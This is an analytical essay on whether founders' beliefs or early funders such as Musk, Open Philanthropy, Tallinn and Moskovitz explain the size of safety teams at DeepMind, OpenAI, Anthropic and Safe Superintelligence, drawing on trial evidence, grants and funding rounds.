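| OpenAI, December 2015 | Musk, October 2014; Altman, February 2015 | Amodei, mid-2016; a team of two in 2017 | Pledges of $1 billion, December 2015, partly from founders |
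| Anthropic, early 2021 | Amodei, debating superintelligence in 2013 | At or soon after founding | $124 million, announced May 2021 |
| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | Sutskever, July 2023 or earlier | No separate team announced | $1 billion, September 2024 |

At all four labs, a founder had voiced concern about AI risk before the lab existed, but only Anthropic clearly had a safety team from the start. DeepMind and OpenAI both began building theirs in 2016, about six years after DeepMind was founded and several months after OpenAI was.

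The founders' beliefs can't explain that shared date, because Legg had been worried since at least 2008. A likelier explanation is that DeepMind had few people to hire in 2010 and few problems to give them. By 2016, partly because of the paper by Amodei and colleagues, the field had a list of problems that researchers could study with ordinary experiments. Anthropic could later start with experienced safety researchers partly because OpenAI had been paying them for four years.

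### What happened when worried founders left OpenAI

OpenAI is the best available test of the common-cause argument because many of its worried founders and early leaders have left while Altman has stayed, apart from a few days in 2023. Musk left in early 2018, the Anthropic group in 2020–21, and Sutskever and Schulman in 2024. If the founding group's shared worry had kept safety staffing up, it should have fallen as the group's members left.

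After the Anthropic split, OpenAI found replacements. Leike joined from DeepMind at about the same time to lead its alignment work. According to *Gods and Demons*, the growing AI safety community supplied staff for the safety groups at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Online forums encouraged members to take jobs at the labs they thought most needed watching. Funding for safety research linked to effective altruism passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that a year over the previous seven years.

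The founders' backgrounds alone don't easily explain how OpenAI could rebuild its safety staff from people who had no part in starting it. The rebuilding fits better with a growing supply of recruits, although someone at OpenAI still had to want to hire them. Altman was in charge, so someone who thinks leaders' beliefs directly determine safety staffing could give him some of the credit.

The departures of 2024 fit the prediction better. Sutskever and Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned in May. Schulman and at least seven other safety researchers had also left by late August, according to Fortune. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the resignations had decimated the group working on advanced AI safety. Wccftech reports that Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic. OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams by 2026, according to Tech Brew.

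On Kolter's count, however, safety staff were about 4.4% of OpenAI's employees in 2026, within the 3.3% to 5% range for 2017, as if the departures had made no difference. But Kolter counted more kinds of job than Amodei did. With the EA Crux Project's narrower estimate of 30 to 50 safety staff, the share would be about 1%, a large fall since 2017. The common-cause argument predicts such a fall, so only the narrower estimate is consistent with it.

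Anthropic is the opposite case, because all seven official co-founders still work there. Nolan puts its staff at more than 5,000. If even a quarter of them worked on safety, that would be at least 1,250 people, over three times Olson's rough total of 373 for four labs. Olson may have counted before much of Anthropic's recent growth and may have left out some safety jobs, but that probably explains only part of the gap. If safety staff made up a large part of the original company, their share has almost certainly fallen, although no founder has left. The founders' backgrounds may explain how Anthropic began, but they did not determine the mix of people it hired once it had products to sell.

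### Founders are leaders too

Amodei was one of Anthropic's founders and had a large part in assembling the group, so crediting the company's safety team to its founders partly means crediting it to him. Hagey and Jin describe the group as coalescing around him. If he picked colleagues because they shared his fear, the founding team was one of the ways his belief affected staffing. In that case, the common-cause argument partly describes the direct path from belief to staffing.

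But the group might have hired many of the same people under an unworried chief executive. Olah would presumably still have wanted an interpretability team, and Clark people to work on policy. The link between those hires and Amodei's worry would then be selection bias rather than cause and effect. The others also didn't need Amodei to make them worried. Olah contributed equally to the 2016 paper, when neither he nor Amodei worked at OpenAI.

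It is impossible to tell whether some hires reflect the chief executive's beliefs or the founders' backgrounds. In January 2025 Anthropic hired Karnofsky to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from more powerful models. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, report that he answered to Kaplan. Karnofsky had also once been Dario Amodei's roommate, and he sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He could easily have got the job under a different chief executive from the same group.

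To tell the explanations apart, we need a case where either the chief executive or the founding team changes and the other stays the same. OpenAI comes closest, but its safety counts are too inconsistent to settle the matter. At DeepMind, Legg, the founder with the clearest early record of concern, was never chief executive, but Hassabis is worried too, so we can't see what Legg would have achieved under a leader who wasn't. We can learn little from Safe Superintelligence's change of chief executive in 2025, when Gross left and Sutskever took over, because Sutskever had been the company's central figure from the start and it publishes no breakdown of its staff.

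Anthropic has had the same chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the same seven co-founders since 2021. If he left and the other six stayed, safety hiring over the next few years would help show whether the chief executive's beliefs affect staffing separately from the founders' influence, especially if his successor cared less about risk. But the founders control most of the votes, and they would probably choose someone who shared their worry.

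## Did funders shape safety at DeepMind and OpenAI?

Founders need funding to hire many people, and several of the first funders of DeepMind and OpenAI were afraid of AI. They may have chosen these labs because the founders already took safety seriously (sorting), or they may have changed the labs afterwards, for example through a board seat or regular advice (influence). The labs would have behaved differently with other funders only if there was influence.

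### Sorting and influence in venture capital

Venture capital has the same puzzle. Companies with more experienced investors are more likely to go public, perhaps because experienced investors give better help, or perhaps because they get the pick of the best companies. Sørensen (2007), in *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, separated the two with a two-sided matching model, in which investors choose companies and companies also choose investors. In simplified form it has two equations:

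V = aW + η

Y = bX + ε

V is the value of a match between an investor and a company, and it determines which investors and companies pair up. Y is the company's prospect of going public. W and X are factors a researcher can observe, including the investor's experience, and η and ε are unobserved factors, such as the quality of the company's idea. A brilliant idea raises both η and ε. It attracts an experienced investor and would help the company succeed even without one, so a simple comparison overstates the investor's contribution. The model has to estimate b, the investor's real contribution, without that error.

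It does so by using the other investors and companies in the market. If a company is the third best of its year, it will probably get an experienced investor when three are looking for deals, but a novice when only two are. The company is equally good in both cases, so any difference in how well it does comes from the investor.

Sørensen applied the model to American venture capital between 1975 and 1995 and found both effects, with sorting almost twice as important as influence. In a hypothetical example, if 30% of companies with experienced investors went public and 21% of the others did, sorting would account for almost six points of the nine-percentage-point difference and influence for a little over three.

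This method needs many companies in markets with different mixes of investors, so that similar companies end up with different backers. Frontier AI doesn't meet those conditions. DeepMind and OpenAI started five years apart, few rich people wanted to fund general AI at either time, and one of them, Elon Musk, funded both. There is also no lab similar to OpenAI that looked for a funder worried about AI risk and had to accept an indifferent one.

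The two-to-one ratio may therefore be quite wrong for AI labs. But even in ordinary start-ups, where investors often sit on boards and give advice, most of their apparent effect was selection. It would be rash to assume that a worried funder made a lab careful without checking whether the lab was careful before the funding.

### DeepMind's investors

Shane Legg was worried about AI risk before DeepMind had any investors, and its founders then looked for money through people who shared his interest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at MIRI, a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superhuman AI for over two decades. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they recall that MIRI introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to their first major funder at a conference it had organised. They now look back on the introduction with ambivalence or regret.

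DeepMind's early investors included Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also helped to found two organisations concerned with existential risk. One of DeepMind's founders had already published on the subject when Tallinn invested. This is consistent with funders choosing labs that already share their concerns, although it doesn't rule out influence later.

Musk's investment is odder, because DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, seems to have alarmed him. In *Empire of AI*, Hao (2025) describes a conversation in the canteen of Musk's rocket factory, not long after the two men met in 2012. Hassabis raised the possibility that AI more intelligent than people could threaten humanity, and said that moving to Mars, Musk's plan for surviving a catastrophe on Earth, would not help because a superintelligence would follow. Musk then put $5 million into DeepMind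 to monitor it. In this account, Hassabis voiced concern before he had Musk's money, and may have got the money by doing so.

Monitoring a company is also a modest aim, since an investor can learn a lot from a small stake without having any control over hiring.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and agreed, at DeepMind's urging, to set up an ethics board. That agreement did not commit Google to employing a given number of safety researchers. DeepMind formed its first dedicated technical safety group about two years later. By then the early investors had sold their shares and lost the leverage those shares gave them. Their earlier advice might have had a delayed effect, but Google was paying the salaries, and the simplest explanation is that people inside DeepMind wanted the group and now had a parent company rich enough to fund it.

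### What Musk wanted from OpenAI

The sale did not reassure Musk, who had been monitoring DeepMind. Hao reports that in 2013, a year before Google bought the lab, Musk argued heatedly with Google's co-founder Larry Page at a birthday party over whether AI surpassing human intelligence was a problem at all. Page thought it was the next stage of evolution.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, emailed Musk. He wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

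*All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) describes the later emails, which became exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In June Altman proposed a lab of seven to ten people in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". In October he suggested that Musk commit $100 million at the start, and asked whether he could add $30 million over five years. The same email proposed a Safety Board, with Altman and Musk as its first two members, that would act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

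In that reply, Musk attached a condition to his money, so influence was at least possible. But the specific safety measures in this exchange came from Altman, who was asking for the money. He may have wanted a Safety Board anyway, or guessed that Musk would like one. Neither man proposed how many safety researchers to hire.

Both seem to have considered openness a large part of the safety plan. In a joint interview quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?*, Altman argued that if many people had AIs, those AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, much as the many decent people in the world restrain the bad ones. He saw the real danger as a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. The essay, which first appeared on the blog Slate Star Codex, objects that this assumes somebody will be able to "use" a superhuman intelligence at all.

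The dispute matters for staffing because a leader who fears that an AI will escape human control has reason to hire people who study how to control it, while a leader who mainly fears that Google will own it can respond by publishing research and competing. OpenAI began with a worried funder and a leader who sounded worried, yet its safety team was still tiny in 2017. That may be less because they were insincere than because they mainly feared Google owning AI.

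Musk also gave much less than he promised. He testified that he gave about $38 million in quarterly donations and office rent, out of an initial pledge of $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). In California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*, Altman puts Musk's contribution at 28% of the nonprofit's funding from 2015 to 2020. Together, these figures imply that the nonprofit raised about $136 million over those years.

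Musk was still OpenAI's biggest backer in 2017 and used that position to seek control. The founders had decided they needed a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computing power. By Altman's account in Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Musk accepted the subsidiary but wanted control of it and most of the equity, and he stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million when he didn't get his way. Altman and Greg Brockman then raised about $50 million from other charitable donors. Altman was a defendant when he said this, but the 2017 emails also show Musk's co-founders worrying about how much control he wanted.

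Musk would say that he wanted control in order to keep the lab safe. According to Axios, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested in cross-examination that Musk's safety concerns grew stronger whenever someone else was in charge. An OpenAI employee also testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Whatever Musk privately feared, the trial evidence shows him bargaining over equity and votes, and a funder can care about both without adding safety staff.

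Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI's alignment team was larger by the time of the Anthropic split nearly three years later. The whole lab grew over the same period, so this doesn't prove that he had held back safety hiring, but the team could evidently grow without his donations.

### Did Altman borrow Musk's worry?

Even if Musk had little effect on staffing, he could still have shaped what Altman, OpenAI's leader, said about AI. According to Hao, Musk alleged in his lawsuit that Altman had mirrored everything Musk had ever said about AI in order to win his trust.

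The order of events gives this some support. Musk's remark about summoning a demon came four months before Altman's warning about superhuman machine intelligence. The two men knew each other by the summer of 2015. Altman often called Musk a childhood hero, and he was about to ask him for a very large sum of money.

OpenAI's funder, Elon Musk, certainly influenced its official language. He drafted the opening of the launch announcement in December 2015, and Field found that the final version stayed close to his draft. But the draft was about spreading AI's benefits widely and doing without financial returns, and it did not warn of extinction. Musk also told Altman that the whole point of the text was to attract talent. A month later, Ilya Sutskever gave a similar reason for sharing research, so some of this language was meant for recruits rather than for Musk.

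In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman*, Hao argues that Altman chose a compelling mission to win over researchers and the public because he could not outspend Google or move first. If she is right, he would have needed a mission even if Musk had never worried about AI.

The counterargument is that Altman was already worried about AI. *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces his two essays on why people should fear machine intelligence and what they should do about it, the first of which came out three months before he proposed the lab to Musk. In the second, he thanked Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, among others, for reading drafts, so he was discussing the risk with people who had worried about it for years. In 2023 he also said Yudkowsky had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

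The essays don't fully refute the charge, since Altman could have been cultivating Musk before asking him for anything. His later behaviour is better evidence. Musk stopped donating in 2017 and eventually became a competitor, which removed any reason to echo him. Yet Altman kept talking about AI in existential terms for another decade, as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* observes, even in a post that called for calmer rhetoric. Flattery of one donor is therefore a poor explanation for the whole record, though Altman may not have been sincere, since by then he had other audiences, including employees and regulators.

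Musk's dates are also muddled. He testified that his concerns crystallised in a 2015 meeting with Page, according to Fortune (2026), while Hao puts their quarrel in 2013. Musk's demon speech in 2014 suggests that he misremembered and had been worried for some time. If 2015 were right, though, Altman might have published his warning before Musk's views had settled.

The trial didn't resolve any of this. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. It answered only the questions about the time limit and didn't rule on the allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). So the verdict isn't evidence of whether Altman was sincere in 2015.

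Musk and Altman probably drew on the same few people and arguments, and Musk probably influenced the wording of OpenAI's mission more than he influenced Altman's beliefs.

### The Open Philanthropy grant

In March 2017 OpenAI gained a funder with a much clearer plan for influence, Open Philanthropy. It gives away most of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it used ideas from effective altruism to guide its AI grants. In a June 2015 email to Musk, Altman had already proposed Moskovitz as one of five people to govern the new lab.

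Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what the money would buy. One of its aims was to increase work on reducing AI risk, both inside OpenAI and elsewhere.

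Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done". He also planned to push for analysis of future policy problems and for good basic research. This was a direct attempt at influence, and the closest any funder came to asking for more safety work in OpenAI's early history.

But the same document contains strong evidence of sorting. In it, Open Philanthropy calls OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us", partly because of their concern about the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI had at first stressed distributing AI broadly, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous. OpenAI had since published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and by the time of the grant the funder knew of no clear disagreements. OpenAI may not have changed its position to get the money, since Sutskever had told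 his co-founders in January 2016, more than a year before the grant, that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer.

OpenAI also approached Open Philanthropy first, asking about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which a lab can spend on anything. It therefore gave up the simplest way to increase safety staff, paying for them directly, and relied on Karnofsky's persuasion.

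There were also personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. By Dario Amodei's count that year, he and Christiano were OpenAI's entire safety team.

That makes it hard to say who influenced whom. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the labs most worth building relationships with. If Amodei and Christiano were among those advisers, OpenAI's safety staff helped bring in the funder that was supposed to strengthen safety. Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, before the grant, so the grant can't explain how the safety team began.

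Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, doubted that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's grant for the money. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, yet it seemed too small to matter much to OpenAI. Hoffman concluded that OpenAI was really getting an endorsement from a respected safety funder. This endorsement could have helped OpenAI recruit safety researchers even if Karnofsky never persuaded the board of anything.

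The point about money looks weaker now. In 2017 OpenAI appeared to have $1 billion behind it, but the trial showed that little of Musk's pledge arrived. If Open Philanthropy paid its $30 million in full, it gave almost four-fifths as much as Musk, and about 22% of the roughly $136 million that the nonprofit raised up to 2020. A donor that large could expect OpenAI to consider its views.

The effect on safety hiring is much harder to trace. The alignment team grew from two or three people in 2017 to seven by the end of 2020, and the three-year grant covered most of that period. Karnofsky's advocacy may have helped, but so may OpenAI's general growth, the supply of new recruits, or Amodei's promotion to head of research. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but answering that requires some idea of how many people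 OpenAI would have hired anyway.

Board minutes might show Karnofsky arguing for more alignment researchers. But his housemates on the safety team presumably wanted that already, and the minutes would not show who had the idea first.

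## What did Anthropic's first investors change?

Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for the grant to OpenAI, both invested in Anthropic in its first months, when it had no product, no revenue and few employees. If risk-concerned funders ever determined how much safety work a lab did, we would most expect to see it at Anthropic.

### Who invested, and what power they got

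On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, a young company's first large sale of shares to outside investors. Tallinn led the round. Moskovitz, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others whom Anthropic did not name also invested.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's Series B, which raised $580 million in April 2022. The other investors included Tallinn, McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, according to *Anthropic*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site.

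| Investor | Round | Tie to effective altruism | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Led A, joined B | Yes | Took no board seat; argued for a director he trusted |
| Dustin Moskovitz | A | Yes | Board observer without a vote |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures) | A and B | Yes | None known |
| James McClave | A and B | None known | None known |
| Eric Schmidt | A | None known | None known |
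| Sam Bankman-Fried (FTX) | Led B | Yes | Non-voting shares |
| Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh | B | Yes | None known |

Anthropic's largest early investor, FTX, had no votes. Tallinn has written that FTX stayed out of the first round and bought $500 million of non-voting shares later, when Anthropic was "well on its way". That was 86% of the Series B and 71% of the $704 million raised across both rounds. Bankman-Fried could make requests of Anthropic but had no votes to enforce them. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy estate later sold the stake.

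Moskovitz could attend board meetings but not vote, according to a New York Times report excerpted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Tallinn wanted somebody else to represent his worries on the board. He said in a 2023 Semafor interview, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, that he had argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who had moved to Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board, which gave the worried investors one sympathetic director. He could question the Amodeis and vote against them, but he could not set the hiring budget alone.

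### Why they say they invested

Tallinn was sceptical about AI risk until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He later met Dario Amodei through MIRI. In November 2020, Kahn (2020) wrote in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn had arguably done more about the threat than any other technology investor. The Anthropic group announced that it was leaving OpenAI a month later, so Tallinn didn't get his concern from Anthropic or invent it to justify a profitable investment.

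He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups in the hope of steering AI towards safety. He was glad that Anthropic would exist as a lab focused on safety, but he also called it "proliferation", because another competitor might push every lab to move faster.

People often ask Tallinn why he funds AI if he fears it. He gives three reasons for his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Prominent AI founders can easily raise money, so he thinks Anthropic would have existed without him. He can give away more when he is richer. And his donations are more necessary if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do well. He accepts that the criticism is partly fair, because even if one person's refusal to invest achieves nothing, it makes sense to ask what would happen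 if everyone who shared his fears followed the same policy.

This is a reasonable case for holding AI shares as a hedge, but it is hard to reconcile with the aim of displacing careless investors. If other investors would have supplied the same amount on the same terms, Tallinn changed nothing at Anthropic by replacing them. His money could have made the lab safer only if theirs would have come with worse conditions.

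The policy also had a practical weakness, because Tallinn could not easily sell shares in a private company, and he has admitted that investing now and donating later doesn't work well if powerful AI arrives very soon. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 should have made selling easier, and according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), the company made him a billionaire. A few weeks after the listing, he told the BBC that AI training "needs to stop" (Dina, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, 2026), which he probably would not have said if he cared mainly about the share price.

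Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and Cari Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing". In early 2025 they moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman would not say which nonprofit. Moskovitz is the biggest funder of AI safety charities, so some of the returns may well pay for safety researchers, though probably at organisations other than Anthropic.

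Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, reportedly advised Moskovitz to invest, and through him Moskovitz could learn a lot about the founders before investing.

Bankman-Fried's motives are harder to judge. He was then the most famous advocate of getting rich to give the money away, and the people he funded included effective altruists who worried about AI. But a jury later convicted him of stealing from FTX's customers, so his account of his motives is less credible than the others'. A large stake in a promising AI lab would also have appealed to an investor who didn't care about safety.

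### Time for research before revenue

Most obviously, the money let Anthropic carry out expensive research while it had nothing to sell. In the 2021 announcement, the company said it planned to spend the Series A on large AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on. It named three lines of work: making large models more reliable, building tools to understand them, and integrating human feedback more closely into how it developed and deployed them. Amodei expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term".

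Those plans would suit a company with many safety staff, but they don't show how many Anthropic had. Amodei also wanted more capable and general systems, and the same training run could serve both aims. In the announcement, Anthropic invited researchers, engineers and operations staff to apply but didn't say how many would work on safety.

Safety researchers' salaries probably cost much less than computing power. If Anthropic had employed 20 safety researchers at a total cost of $500,000 each per year, the bill would have been $10 million a year, or 8% of the Series A. A charitable donor could have covered that. Computing power would have been harder for donors to fund. Tallinn's round alone raised about as much as all the safety research funding linked to effective altruism in 2021.

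The first investors may therefore have had more effect on what Anthropic's safety researchers could study than on how many there were. Anthropic said it built large models because some dangers, and some methods for dealing with them, appear only at that scale. A charity with the same 20 people and no large model could not have studied these.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, around the time of the Series B, and used it for safety research before releasing it to the public. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released it much earlier, which fits Amodei's account of the delay. Anthropic had just raised $580 million and could afford to wait, while a lab about to run out of money might have had to start charging customers. But the wish to wait seems to have come from Amodei and his colleagues.

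### A signal to recruits

The investors' names may also have helped Anthropic recruit safety researchers. Anthropic announced Tallinn and Moskovitz as backers in a post that also advertised jobs, and in it Amodei said the investors supported the company's mission. A safety researcher who had never met the founders could infer that two of the field's main donors had looked into Anthropic and approved.

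Nolan reports that many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism, where the investors' names would have mattered most. But these employees would also have known of the founders, whose research and contacts were familiar there, so their joining doesn't show that the investors attracted them.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for years, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly because he didn't want others to take his investment as approval of the company's plans. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in its favour.

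It doesn't show that Tallinn's endorsement brought in anyone who would otherwise have stayed away. Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell followed the founders from OpenAI months before Anthropic announced its investors, and hardly needed his opinion of people they had already worked with. Another employee who joined in 2021 later explained the decision without mentioning investors, saying that Anthropic had seemed an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well.

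Tallinn considers it plausible that pointing to "aligned" investors helped with early recruiting, but says he isn't sure. Since he led the round, he could easily have claimed more credit. Anthropic's application records might help test this. If far more safety researchers applied in the weeks after the announcement, and some of them gave the investors as a reason, that would suggest the investors helped attract them. A jump in applications alone would prove little, because the founders' own publicity reached applicants on the same day.

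### Pressure on decisions

Moskovitz came away from talking to Amodei believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. Singh, who worked for Bankman-Fried, reportedly got the same impression. On this understanding, Anthropic would build powerful models for safety research but would not release one ahead of its competitors' products.

This would be the best example of funders shaping the lab if the investors had obtained a firm promise not to advance the frontier. Some Anthropic employees later said this had never been an explicit commitment, only a fair description of the company's priorities at the time. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did advance the frontier. Amodei may have changed his mind or been vague, or the investors may have heard what they hoped to hear. In each case, the investors had relied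 on an impression from a conversation, and Moskovitz had no board vote he could use to hold Anthropic to it.

Tallinn also had a public disappointment. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, organised the pause letter of March 2023, but Anthropic did not sign it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn told Semafor that his "Plan A" had failed, and complained about labs that were worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the problem. He still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than the other labs he had seen, but he wasn't sure anybody should be doing what it did.

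Later investors have also struggled to influence Amodei. Z Finance describes a closed meeting with investors and advisers in 2026 at which a director suggested an advertising campaign about AI's benefits, such as new medicines. Amodei immediately refused because he thought the issue was more existential than anything earlier technology companies had faced. Other investors complained that he ignored even industry veterans on serious threats to the company, including its conflict with the Pentagon.

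This bears on whether funders cause leaders to voice concern. By 2026 a member of Anthropic's board was asking for a more cheerful message, but Amodei kept to his gloomy one. He may have had more reason to please his backers in 2021, when he needed Tallinn's money. But he had been worried since long before the company existed, and Tallinn had known him for years, so he had little need to pretend.

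None of these disputes was about the number of safety researchers. Muehlhauser or Moskovitz may have pressed for more safety researchers in board meetings, where outsiders would not hear about it. Or they may have been content with the team the founders were already building.

### Had the founders already chosen safety?

The main objection to crediting the investors is that they chose Anthropic because its founders had planned a lot of safety work before taking any money. Tallinn had good reason to expect that work. He had met Amodei regularly at OpenAI and had offered to fund safety research there, although he ultimately put no money into that lab.

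Accounts differ on whether Tallinn or Amodei contacted the other first. Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei immediately after hearing that he was leaving OpenAI. Forbes.kz reports that Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. Both could be true, and both fit sorting better than influence, since Tallinn doesn't persuade reluctant founders to care about safety in either account.

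The founders also chose their investors. Tallinn believes they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy, and he is certain they could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better price. If so, the founders' worry about risk led them both to hire safety staff and to look for investors who would leave them alone. Anthropic would then have had both worried funders and safety researchers even if the funders had changed nothing.

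But investors can still push founders who choose safety toward other work. Venture capital funds eventually have to return money to their own backers, so if one had led the Series A, it might have asked for a board seat, a launch date or a revenue target. The founders might have agreed, and then hired salespeople and product engineers in 2021 with money they had meant for research. On this view, Tallinn and Moskovitz helped mostly by not making such demands.

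Anthropic's next round, the Series C in 2023, gives some idea of the alternative, though the comparison is weak. Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital joined the board, and Anthropic planned to use the money to grow its products and support business customers as well as to further safety research. But by then Anthropic had a product and ChatGPT had shown how large the market was, so the founders may have wanted to expand regardless of who invested. Razavi's board seat also doesn't prove that she argued for less safety work.

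Venture capital might not have been so demanding, since venture firms supplied much of Safe Superintelligence's first $1 billion before it had anything to sell. That was in 2024, when investors were much keener on AI than in early 2021, but it shows that some will fund research before there is a product if they want the founders badly enough.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners now hold most of the company's non-voting stock. Since other large investors have also accepted shares without votes, Bankman-Fried's lack of votes doesn't prove that he was unusually generous, either. It may be that the founders could bargain hard with any investor.

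The disagreement depends on what other funding was available to the founders in early 2021. They may still have a list of the backers they considered and some term sheets, which set out an investor's proposed price and conditions. Suppose a venture firm offered a higher price in return for a board seat and a product within a year, and the founders turned it down. We could then say that Tallinn's round protected the research plan, and the difference in price would show roughly how much money the founders were willing to give up to protect it.

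The first investors probably changed little except who funded Anthropic, if rival firms would have offered the same money with no more conditions. But if nobody else would have offered close to $124 million, Tallinn overestimated how easily Anthropic could have raised it, and he and the other early backers deserve much more credit for the lab's early safety work.

To find out how many safety researchers a different investor would have tolerated, we would need the founders' hiring plans from before and after they agreed terms with Tallinn. A rejected term sheet would not show this. If the founders planned to hire 15 safety researchers in January 2021 and the same number in June, his money paid for a decision they had already made, but if the number rose after he asked for more, he changed their plans.

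## What happened to safety at Anthropic when its investors changed?

Anthropic's hiring plans from 2021 are private, but its later history provides another way to separate its funders' influence from its founders'. Since 2023, nearly all its new money has come from technology companies, investment firms, state funds and, finally, the stock market, while all seven official co-founders have stayed. If risk-concerned funders such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz sustained safety staffing, it should have weakened as new shares reduced their stakes in the company, whereas it should have held up if the founders sustained it.

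### Where the money came from

Google bought about 10% of Anthropic for a reported $300 million in early 2023, and Amazon agreed that September to invest up to $4 billion. Both are strategic investors, meaning they invest in a lab they also supply or buy from. They rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models, and build competing ones.

In 2024 FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its stake in Anthropic, by far the largest investment in the company by anyone tied to effective altruism. In March it agreed to sell about two-thirds of the shares for $884 million. The biggest buyer, at about $500 million, was ATIC Third International Investment, a company linked to the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala. The estate sold the rest within months for about $452 million. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money, citing national security, so it had some say in who replaced FTX.

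FTX collapsed in November 2022, and for the next 16 months its Anthropic shares belonged to an estate whose job was to repay creditors. If Sam Bankman-Fried had ever pressed Anthropic to hire safety staff, that pressure ended well before Abu Dhabi bought shares. The sale also put no money into Anthropic, so the buyers weren't funding salaries there.

In July 2025 Wired reported on a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment directly from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He wanted purely financial investment that gave the investors no control, but he worried that the prospect of more money later would give them a kind of soft power and make their requests harder to refuse. He planned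 to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to anything else, and to hold firm if investors asked for other concessions.

The memo describes how an investor with no votes could still change a lab, and it was written by the person such an investor would have to persuade. It is also evidence that he saw the danger and meant to resist it. But the requests he had in mind were about things like building data centres in the region, not the number of safety researchers.

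State funds from Singapore and Qatar joined Anthropic's next round that September, and Abu Dhabi's MGX joined the one after.

| Date | Investor or event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Google | About $300 million |
| September 2023 | Amazon | Up to $4 billion |
| October 2023 | Google | Up to $2 billion |
| March–June 2024 | FTX estate sells its stake, partly to an Abu Dhabi buyer | About $1.3 billion, paid to the estate |
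| November 2024 | Amazon | $4 billion more |
| September 2025 | Series F, including state funds from Singapore and Qatar | $13 billion |
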